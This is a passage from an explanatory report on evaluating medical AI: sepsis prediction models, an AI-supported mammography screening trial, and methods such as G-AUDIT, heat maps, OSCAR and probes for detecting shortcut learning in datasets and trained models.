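In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction system, which uses a different type of model and which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems.

| Health system | AUC before the sepsis criteria were met | AUC before staff showed signs of suspicion |
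|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores produced after staff had acted, which is good evidence that it depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system. The original version, running silently on the same patients, had a lower AUC at every site.

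That comparison may favour the new version, because only its alerts reached the staff. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, making the prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, even though they would benefit most from a warning.

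False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for these patients.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. The study did not measure whether either version saved lives.

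Many developers train sepsis models to predict when patients will meet a standard definition called Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met that definition. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 an hour or two ahead and still warn doctors later than they would want to start treatment.

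### A randomised trial of mammography screening

The strongest evidence in favour of a medical AI system in this area comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden.

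Conti, Capetti and colleagues describe the AI group's procedure in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks, which may have limited automation bias.

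*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the numbers of cancers found.

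| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

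The 12% reduction in interval cancers is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not worse by more than 20%. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

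Sensitivity can also rise without any fall in interval cancers. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the underlying numbers similar. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that the other group's next screening round would find. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Both kinds raise sensitivity because they count as cancers found. If AI had found the same 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

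Conti and colleagues raise the concern about overdiagnosis because, in the trial's early results, the AI group had more in situ cancers (60 compared with 38), which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the final results, however, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole gain. Longer follow-up would show whether finding these cancers earlier saves lives.

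### Benefit without knowledge of the features

MASAI randomly assigned participants to one of two ways of organising screening, so the extra cancers found were probably due to the AI-supported procedure. The trial does not show which features of a mammogram produced the risk scores.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the score depends partly on which scanner took the image, and that women with a higher risk of cancer more often go to the clinic with the newer scanner. Two radiologists would then read more of the images from that clinic and might find more cancers there. The trial would correctly report a benefit, but the system would lose that advantage in a region where every clinic had the same scanner, or where women at lower risk used the newer one.

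*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that the trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. Health services that use similar equipment and procedures to screen similar women have good reason to expect similar results. Although the trial was large and randomised, it is weaker evidence for services that differ in these respects.

Total counts can also hide harm to a small group. If a shortcut gave misleadingly low scores to 2% of the women in the AI group, it would affect about 1,060 women. At the rate in the group without AI, about two of them would have interval cancers. If the shortcut doubled that number to four, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. However, a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so a low score only reduced the number of readers from two to one. A hospital that let the system clear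 mammograms on its own would lose that protection, and the trial would not be evidence that doing so was safe.

### Tracing harm to a shortcut

None of these studies traced an injury to a shortcut. The vignette and reader studies involved no treatment decisions for real patients, and the sepsis evaluations measured prediction accuracy.

Entries in AI incident databases can be mistaken for cases of patient harm when they record only research findings. One example is in the monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and covers research by Dawood and colleagues on cancer biomarkers. *AI Cancer Pathology Tools Risk Unreliable Diagnoses Due to Shortcut Learning* classifies the finding as a hazard because such tools could plausibly cause harm, and states that nobody has reported any. An AI system generated the explanation for that classification.

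Harm from a shortcut would be hard to document even if it were common. Models without shortcuts also make mistakes, so a single wrong prediction is not enough to identify a shortcut as the cause. Suppose a sepsis model gives no alert until a doctor suspects sepsis. If everyone misses a patient's sepsis, the record will show a late diagnosis and no alert, and staff reviewing the case would have little reason to blame the software. Kamran and colleagues could detect the pattern only by comparing the timing of scores and orders across tens of thousands of hospital stays.

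When a patient is injured after a clinician follows a false alarm, the injury may be recorded as the result of the clinician's decision, with no mention of the model. To connect an injury to a shortcut, investigators would need the model's input, its score at the time and evidence of how the score affected the decision. They would then need to change the suspected feature and rerun the same version of the model, which outsiders usually cannot do with a proprietary product. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that patients have not been harmed.

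### What regulators expect users to understand

Before the vignette study, regulatory guidance had called for AI models to include explanations to protect against their errors. The study's results suggest that showing clinicians an explanation is not enough, at least for image-based explanations like those it tested.

The European Union's AI Act covers systems used in high-impact areas such as health care. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, users are expected under the Act to understand how reliable a tool is and how likely it is to be biased. This is different from requiring a test for shortcuts. A hospital could tell its doctors a sepsis model's overall accuracy and warn them that it might be biased, but they would still not know that its accuracy disappeared when they most needed its warnings unless someone had looked for that fault and told them.

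The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Hospitals can check the models they already use without waiting for those dates. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting the new sepsis model test it on local patients. A hospital whose records include the times of orders could also compare the model's accuracy before and after staff first suspected sepsis.

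## Auditing a dataset before a model is trained

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's original sepsis model before researchers showed how little warning it gave. Developers can find some faults much earlier by checking the data, because a model can learn a feature as a shortcut only if the feature helps predict the target in the training data and can be recovered from the input. If rulers appear equally often beside cancers and harmless moles, detecting them does not help a model tell the two apart. A patient's postcode may predict cancer, but a model that sees only photographs cannot use it unless the photographs contain clues to it.

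*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that turns these conditions into two scores for each attribute. An attribute is anything recorded about an example, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the target, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed the method. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

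Developers need to audit a dataset only once for each task, whereas they would have to audit each new trained model separately. They can also audit their test data, which may contain the same shortcuts.

### Measuring utility

G-AUDIT measures utility as the mutual information between an attribute *A* and the target *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*A*)

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the target, a measure of how uncertain the diagnosis is before anyone looks at the attribute. H(*Y*|*A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a group in which a share *p* of lesions are cancers, the entropy in bits is

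H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The invented collection of 1,000 photographs from the first ruler example, with 200 cancers, gives these values.

| Group | Photographs | Cancers | Share with cancer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 0.722 |
| With a ruler | 280 | 120 | 42.9% | 0.985 |
| Without a ruler | 720 | 80 | 11.1% | 0.503 |

The remaining uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503 = 0.638 bits, so the ruler's mutual information is 0.722 − 0.638 = 0.084 bits, or about 12% of the original uncertainty. This is the same quantity as the fall in average loss from 0.50 to 0.44 in that example, which used natural logarithms. A model using the attribute alone could therefore lower its cross-entropy by at most the mutual information.

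Raw mutual information is biased towards attributes with many categories. A serial number unique to each photograph would identify every diagnosis in the dataset, but it would be useless for a new patient. G-AUDIT therefore adjusts for the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match. On that scale, the ruler's utility is about 0.1.

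### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, the auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. They divide the dataset into several parts, train on all but one, and predict the attribute for the part they left out. They repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the recorded attribute and these predictions.

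When a disease affects how an image looks, a model can predict an attribute from signs of the disease alone. Suppose researchers assign an imaginary mark to 80% of cancers and 20% of benign lesions, without changing any picture. A network that recognised cancer perfectly could predict the mark with 80% accuracy, and auditors could wrongly conclude that the mark is visible. They can avoid this error by training separate attribute models on the cancers and the benign lesions, which holds the diagnosis fixed. Within either group, nothing distinguishes the pictures assigned a mark from the rest.

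In *Data AUDIT*, the predecessor of G-AUDIT, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks could predict a nonexistent mark from skin-lesion images. The networks predicted it well above chance when it was strongly associated with malignancy. Once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis, every 95% interval for the mark's detectability included zero.

The researchers also checked that the correction did not hide real marks. They added random noise to some images and made it gradually fainter, past the point where people could see it. Detectability stayed at 0.997 or above until the noise was very faint, then fell to 0.05, though even then a statistical test detected the noise. At a tenth of that noise strength, both the corrected score and an ordinary AUC were close to chance.

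Holding the diagnosis fixed does not work if the attribute never varies within a diagnosis. In the COVID-19 collections where positive and negative images came from entirely different datasets, the positive images would all have the same source, so there would be nothing to predict. But source would also have a utility of 1, because it fully determines the diagnosis, and that would be enough reason not to train on such a collection.

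### When holding the target fixed creates a false association

In other tasks the inputs affect the target, as when a patient's condition on admission affects whether they survive. Holding the target fixed can then create an association that does not exist among patients as a whole.

Suppose 400 patients arrive in intensive care, 100 with only an injury, 100 with only an infection, 100 with both and 100 with neither. The two conditions are unrelated, since half of the injured patients have an infection and so do half of the uninjured patients. Now suppose everyone with either condition dies. Among the 300 who die, half of the injured patients have an infection, but all of the uninjured patients do. A model trained only on the deaths could use the absence of injury to predict infection.

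In statistics, a collider is a variable that two others both affect. For tasks like this one, Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability without holding the target fixed. Auditors therefore have to know or assume whether the target affects the input or the reverse. If they don't know, they can calculate detectability with and without holding the target fixed and see whether the results differ.

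### The skin-lesion audit

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs. They excluded images with missing attributes and grouped the original diagnoses into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
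| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues reported these values in their first preprint, in March 2025. A later revision left them unchanged but added confidence intervals to the plot of the results.

The year and the image's dimensions rank highest on both measures, although they are not properties of the patient. Image size may indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, because cameras save pictures at different sizes. ICT Health describes a skin-cancer dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. In such a dataset, anything that identifies the camera also helps to predict cancer.

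Standardising the size of images is a weak defence against irrelevant features. The researchers had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before training the attribute networks, so a network could not use the number of pixels. It must have used traces that survived resizing, such as differences in sharpness or proportions, or other signs of the camera. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that image models became more sensitive to such traces when trained on data in which image compression correlated with the subject of the picture.

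Year, height and width may reflect the same underlying difference between clinics, so their high scores don't show that there are three separate faults. Age has about two-thirds of the utility of year, but it is much harder to detect in the pictures and is a risk factor for skin cancer.

Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but has a utility of zero, so knowing it would not help a model predict cancer in this collection. A model could still work less well on some skin colours than on others. For example, if the collection contained few cancers on dark skin, a model might not learn to recognise them well, even if the cancer rate was the same in every group.

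The macro-averaged F1 score, a more common accuracy measure, would have ranked the attributes differently. It gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1, and the attribute networks scored higher on sex (0.736) than on image width (0.510). But guessing scores about 0.5 on an attribute with two balanced categories and much less on one with many. Adjusting for chance makes the two attributes comparable.

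The earlier audit by Pavlak and colleagues pointed to a similar problem in HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites. They kept 7,387 images after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and surgical ink. They left age, sex and lesion location out of the ranking because these are clinically relevant. Rulers and ink are the best-known shortcuts in skin images, but in this collection the source had higher utility and detectability than either.

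### Calibration with a synthetic watermark

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own, and Drenkow and colleagues warn that scores from different datasets are not easily comparable. They therefore estimate how much harm a shortcut of the same utility could do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create an artificial attribute that initially matches the diagnosis in every image.
2. Reverse its value in a random selection of images to reduce its utility to the desired level.
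3. Add a visible watermark to the images according to this attribute, so that it is fully detectable, and train a diagnostic model on the result.
4. Test the model on images where the watermark has the same link to the diagnosis as in training, then on images where every benign lesion has the watermark and no cancer does.

When the watermark's utility matched that of year, height or width, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the reversed images. If cancers and benign lesions were equally common, a watermark with a utility of 0.05 would match the diagnosis in only about 63% of images. A model that used only this watermark would have an AUC of 0.63 on the first test and 0 on the reversed images. The trained models' AUC fell by much less, which suggests that they still relied mostly on the rest of the picture.

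The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. A watermark is easier to detect than a camera's traces, and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the link fully. Part of the drop also occurs because the watermark had raised the model's score on the first test, so the model's AUC may be less than 0.2 below that of a model trained without a watermark. However, Drenkow and colleagues call the result only an approximate upper bound. They calibrate one attribute at a time, and a model that relied on several shortcuts could lose more if all of them changed together.

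Pavlak and colleagues provide better evidence that the two scores identify attributes that affect a model. They added artefacts to skin images, with different strengths of association with malignancy, and measured how much each one reduced the AUC of a diagnostic network. The audit detected 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and association. The other four involved slight image compression, which changed the AUC by less than 0.001 on average. Attributes with higher utility caused larger drops in AUC. Among attributes of equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger drops, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. These were artificial changes to one collection, so the relationship may be less consistent for attributes that occur naturally.

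### Clinical notes and intensive care

The same method works on text. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 short passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. Annotators had labelled each passage by whether its wording stigmatised the patient. For example, "claims" can express doubt when a note describes how often a patient brushes their teeth, but not when it refers to insurance claims. The passages covered three tasks: doubt about a patient's credibility, compliance with medical advice, and descriptions of appearance or behaviour.

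The medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for the compliance and appearance tasks. A model is therefore more likely to learn the style of a department than to use race or sex directly. A model that relied on specialty could still have different error rates across races and sexes, because specialty is linked to both attributes. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

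It was unclear whether the text affected the labels or the labels reflected something that affected the text, so the researchers calculated detectability both with and without holding the label fixed. The differences between the two calculations were fairly small. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other tasks. This fits an earlier study of the same notes, in which sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute that researchers could recover from the trained models above baseline.

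The researchers audited 34,386 intensive care patient records with 40 features. The task was to predict death from information recorded in the first 24 hours. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing temperature, for example, appeared in the data as a negative number, which any model could detect. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable. For attributes with the utility that some of these had, the calibration gave a worst-case drop in AUC of up to 0.2.

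These attributes are harder to judge than a camera. A missing laboratory result may mean that the staff considered the patient healthy, or that the hospital rarely orders that test. A ventilator indicates serious illness, but hospitals may differ in when they use one. A model that learns from either could still be useful in the hospital that supplied the data, but it is riskier to use at a hospital with different practices, or if the original hospital changes its own.

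The researchers used six types of model to predict the attributes, and the detectability scores sometimes differed between models. They suggest using several models of different complexity, since one model may easily detect an attribute that another misses.

### Simpler checks

Without training a model, developers can learn a good deal from a table of disease rates by attribute. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the distributions of scanners, ages and diagnoses across different parts of a dataset. For example, the choice of scanner should not depend on a patient's age, but the diagnosis reasonably may.

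Such a table would have exposed the problem in the mammography study by Tsue and colleagues, where cancer was far more common in the British exams than in the American ones. In that study's test set, knowing the country removes about 36% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, three times as much as the ruler does in the invented collection. The table also shows which group has more disease and how many patients it contains, which a utility score leaves out. It does not show whether a model could recognise the country from the image.

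Training a network to name the source of each image tests whether the images reveal where they came from. Torralba and Efros introduced the idea, using a classifier that could tell 12 ordinary image datasets apart with 39% accuracy, compared with 8% by chance. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) describes their experiment and a later one with four collections of brain scans, where accuracy was 66%, compared with 25% by chance. For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect identification of four large public collections, similar to the result for mammograms from Canada and elsewhere.

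*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) investigated which features of chest X-rays let networks identify the collection an image came from. The networks remained highly accurate no matter how the researchers altered the images, even when they shuffled parts of the picture. The researchers conclude that brightness and texture reveal the source much more than anatomy does.

But a model can't use a detectable source as a shortcut if the source has no link to the diagnosis. Source prediction measures detectability, and a table of diagnosis rates by source measures utility. A developer with only one suspect attribute could learn most of what G-AUDIT would show by doing both. G-AUDIT is more useful when there are dozens of attributes to rank, or when the attribute network might be recognising the disease instead of the attribute.

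*Label leakage through file headers* (2026) proposes an acceptance test to run on mammography datasets before training. The test checks whether someone could recover the labels from information with no diagnostic value, such as the images' file headers. A failure is a reason to investigate that released copy of the dataset, not necessarily a criticism of its creators. The paper also rejects using a pass as a certificate of quality.

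*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* tries to predict how accurate a model will be at another hospital, which none of these checks does. It uses a measure of bias in how hospitals acquired their data. Across records of 207,487 patients in 13 datasets, ordinary evaluation overestimated accuracy on external data by an average of 20%, while estimates that accounted for the bias were off by an average of 4%. G-AUDIT's calibration instead estimates the loss in a worst case that may never occur.

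### What a dataset audit can miss

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 audit did not include rulers, so it could not have flagged the cue that Novoa noticed. The HAM10000 audit could rank rulers and ink because other researchers had published extra information about what the images contained. Drenkow and colleagues claim that their method would automatically detect shortcuts such as chest drains, which earlier researchers found by inspecting images, but it can do so only if the dataset already records which patients have a drain. Otherwise someone must first suspect that drains are a shortcut and label them.

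An audit can also miss an attribute whose relation to the diagnosis varies between hospitals. Suppose rulers appear beside 80% of cancers and 20% of benign lesions at one hospital, and these percentages are reversed at another hospital with the same size and cancer rate. Across both hospitals, rulers appear beside half of the cancers and half of the benign lesions, so their utility is zero. A model that recognised the hospital could still use the ruler at both, as the networks of Marty and colleagues did with watermarks and colours. G-AUDIT assumes that related variables share some mutual information, which is false for the ruler and the diagnosis in this example. Auditors could test pairs of attributes together, though the number of tests would grow quickly.

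A high score can also be a false alarm. Features that doctors legitimately use should have high utility and detectability, and the method cannot distinguish them from shortcuts without medical knowledge. Utility also measures how much an attribute reveals on its own, which may be much more than it adds to the rest of the image. If one clinic has more cancers only because its patients have more suspicious-looking lesions, a model that judges the lesions well might gain little by identifying the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues therefore treat a high-ranking attribute as a hypothesis about what a future model might rely on, to be tested once that model exists.

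## Auditing a trained model

Auditors can test whether a trained model relies on the features that a dataset audit such as G-AUDIT flagged. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024, analyses 37 of them in detail, and concludes that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it.

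The review also calls for standard benchmarks for detection methods. Without them, the best check on a method is to plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether the method finds it. Much of the evidence about audit methods comes from such experiments.

Heat maps, and probes that read information from a model's internal values, can suggest that the model relies on an irrelevant feature. To confirm this, auditors have to change either the image or the training and measure the effect.

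### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, a common way to make heat maps, uses one of the last layers of an image network, where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid. At each position in the grid, the network holds a number *A*ₖ for every visual pattern *k* that it has learned. Grad-CAM combines these numbers:

heat at a position = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ)

The weight *w*ₖ is how much a small increase in pattern *k* would raise the model's score, averaged across positions. Software then stretches the grid over the original image. With ResNet50, a standard network, and an image 224 pixels wide, the grid has only 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the edge of a small mole and the end of a ruler can fall in the same cell.

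*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models that relied on irrelevant features. The researchers added artefacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested heat maps, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user defines, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if people could not easily see it, as with a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

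Heat maps mark locations in an image, so they can reveal that a model relies on a ruler but may miss its reliance on blur or a scanner's brightness, which affect the whole image. A model that relied on brightness might produce a heat map centred on the lungs, which would falsely reassure a radiologist. Heat maps can also raise convincing false alarms. In the study of bone radiographs, most heat maps emphasized the printed labels, yet covering the labels and retraining the model barely changed the AUC.

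*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more encouraging. It proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. Even so, an auditor with only one model's heat maps has to judge by eye what a normal map would look like. A second model, trained without the shortcut, would provide a comparison.

### Comparing the heat maps of three models

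*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method from King's College London and the University of Warwick for checking whether a disease model relies on a suspected attribute such as sex. The auditors train two extra models on data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. One is a reference model that detects the same disease, and the other predicts sex.

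They then make heat maps from all three models for every test image, divide each map into regions and rank the regions by their average heat. For each model, they take the median rank of each region across all images, which gives a profile of the regions the model tends to rely on. If the disease model relies on sex, its profile should resemble the sex model's.

Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, since all three models look mostly at the chest. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference model's profile can explain:

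*r*(D, S | R) = [*r*(D, S) − *r*(D, R) *r*(S, R)] / √{[1 − *r*(D, R)²] [1 − *r*(S, R)²]}

D, S and R are the profiles of the disease, sex and reference models. A correlation of 0.6 between D and S can look suspicious even when the reference model accounts for nearly all of it. For example, if R has a correlation of 0.7 with D and 0.8 with S, the partial correlation between D and S, controlling for R, is only 0.09.

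Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models that detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They planted a shortcut by choosing training images so that 4,975 of the 5,000 with an effusion came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without one came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet50 and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the images. It was 0.89 in a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease.

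The researchers then weakened the shortcut in steps until 40% of the training images were exceptions to it. On the chest X-rays, the partial correlation fell towards zero, and accuracy in the worst-served group rose. This is better evidence for the method than the high correlations alone, because it shows that the measure changes with the strength of the shortcut, which the researchers controlled.

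The method's significance tests deserve less confidence. They compare the observed correlation with correlations obtained by randomly shuffling the regions, which treats each region as an independent observation. But the researchers divided some images into 256 regions, and a heat map from the last layers of ResNet50 has only 49 distinct cells. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar heat values, and shuffling can make a correlation look more significant than it is.

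A high partial correlation also does not prove reliance, because two models can look at the same region for different reasons. In one experiment, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and increased that of regions linked to the task. On the chest X-rays, ResNet50's accuracy in the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. On celebrity portraits, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, the same treatment raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. The researchers suggest that signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that an effusion has no fixed position. If so, OSCAR can detect a shortcut without locating it precisely enough to remove it.

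OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, a recorded attribute to test, and enough data to train two more models. A developer can usually meet these conditions, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually cannot.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that auditors train to predict an attribute, such as female sex, from a model's internal values, without changing the model. The attribute should be equally common in images with and without the disease, because otherwise the probe could predict the attribute from signs of the disease alone.

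Achara and colleagues applied probes for sex to the models with the planted shortcut and to the reference models trained on balanced data.

| Images and network | Probe AUC, model with planted shortcut | Probe AUC, reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

For ResNet50 on the chest X-rays, the probe's AUC was nearly the same for both models, although the reference model was much more accurate in its worst group. An auditor who treated an AUC of 0.9 as proof of a shortcut would have concluded that both models used one. Achara and colleagues conclude that probes do not reliably show whether a model relies on a feature. For InceptionV3, however, balancing the data lowered the probe's AUC by 0.119. A probe can therefore give some information about reliance, but only if there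 is another model to compare with.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays and several other types of medical image, even though experts cannot see what the networks use. Models trained on many image collections could therefore use race as a shortcut, and a clinician who inspects the images or heat maps may not notice. The finding does not show that a model trained to detect pneumonia bases its diagnoses on race.

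A failed probe does not prove that a model lacks the information either. Most probes are linear (they add up the internal values with fixed weights), and a network can store information in other forms. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with photographs of birds. After a standard technique removed linear traces of the background from a middle layer of a network, a new linear probe detected the background with an AUC of 0.59, not far above chance, but a more flexible probe still exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Auditors should therefore try more than one type of probe, on more than one layer, before they report that a model does not encode an attribute.

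### Shortcut testing

Shortcut testing goes further than a probe because it changes how strongly a model encodes the attribute. Brown and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) do this by training a series of models, each with an extra output that predicts the attribute. Depending on the setting, training pushes the model to encode either more or less information about the attribute in the internal values that its outputs share.

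Suppose five versions of a model encode age to different degrees, with probe AUCs from 0.60 to 0.90. If the gap in sensitivity between younger and older patients rises steadily from 2 to 12 percentage points as the AUC rises, the unfairness depends on age information. If the gap stays at 8 or 9 points, the cause is probably something else, such as a disease that is harder to see in one age group, and removing age information from the model would do little good.

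Balancing the training data made ResNet50 considerably fairer but changed the probe's AUC by only 0.015. This is a problem for the approach, because a relationship between encoding and fairness is hard to detect when the measured encoding barely changes. The penalty may also damage features that indicate the disease, particularly if the attribute and the disease affect the same parts of the image. Accuracy would then fall in every group, and the gap between groups could shrink for that reason alone.

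The method also tests a family of models. It can show that this architecture, trained on these data, tends to use age as a shortcut, which helps a developer who is still choosing how to train. To use the method on a product already on sale, auditors would need the product's training data and code.

### Generated counterfactuals

With a single finished model, auditors can change the image instead. The experiments with surgical ink and scale bars tested features that someone already suspected. Image-generating software can help find features that nobody has suspected. It alters a picture little by little, keeping it realistic, until the classifier's answer changes from benign to malignant or the reverse. Auditors then compare the two pictures and describe the differences.

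In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers in this way, with physicians describing the differences. The classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion, and to others that they should have ignored, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map would miss colour balance because it has no specific location in the image.

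An image generator often changes several features at once. If rulers and irregular borders both appeared with cancer in its training images, it may add both when prompted for a more malignant image. Auditors then need a second round of tests that change one feature at a time. Suppose the medical model gives the original image a 0.30 probability of cancer and the altered one 0.70. Adding only the ruler gives 0.62, and changing only the border gives 0.38. In log-odds, the ruler accounts for 1.34 of the total change of 1.69, or 79%, and the border for 0.36. These two effects add up to the total here, apart from rounding, but in a real network they may not, because a ruler could matter more beside an irregular border.

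The method also depends on what physicians notice and can put into words. They may describe a visible change that didn't affect the score and overlook a faint one that did. A generator can only produce the kinds of variation it has learned, so a feature missing from its training images, such as a new brand of ruler, will not appear in the results.

### Several shortcuts behind one attribute

An attribute such as the hospital can affect different images in different ways. The clue to the hospital may be a printed label in one X-ray and the shape of the border in another. OSCAR averages over a whole dataset, which could hide both.

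*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the three models' heat maps within each image. The method produces two maps per image, one of the regions that support agreement with the attribute model and one of the regions that support agreement with the reference model. A standard algorithm sorts these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns. Auditors still have to name the attribute in advance, so the method can find different forms of a suspected shortcut but cannot find a wholly unsuspected one.

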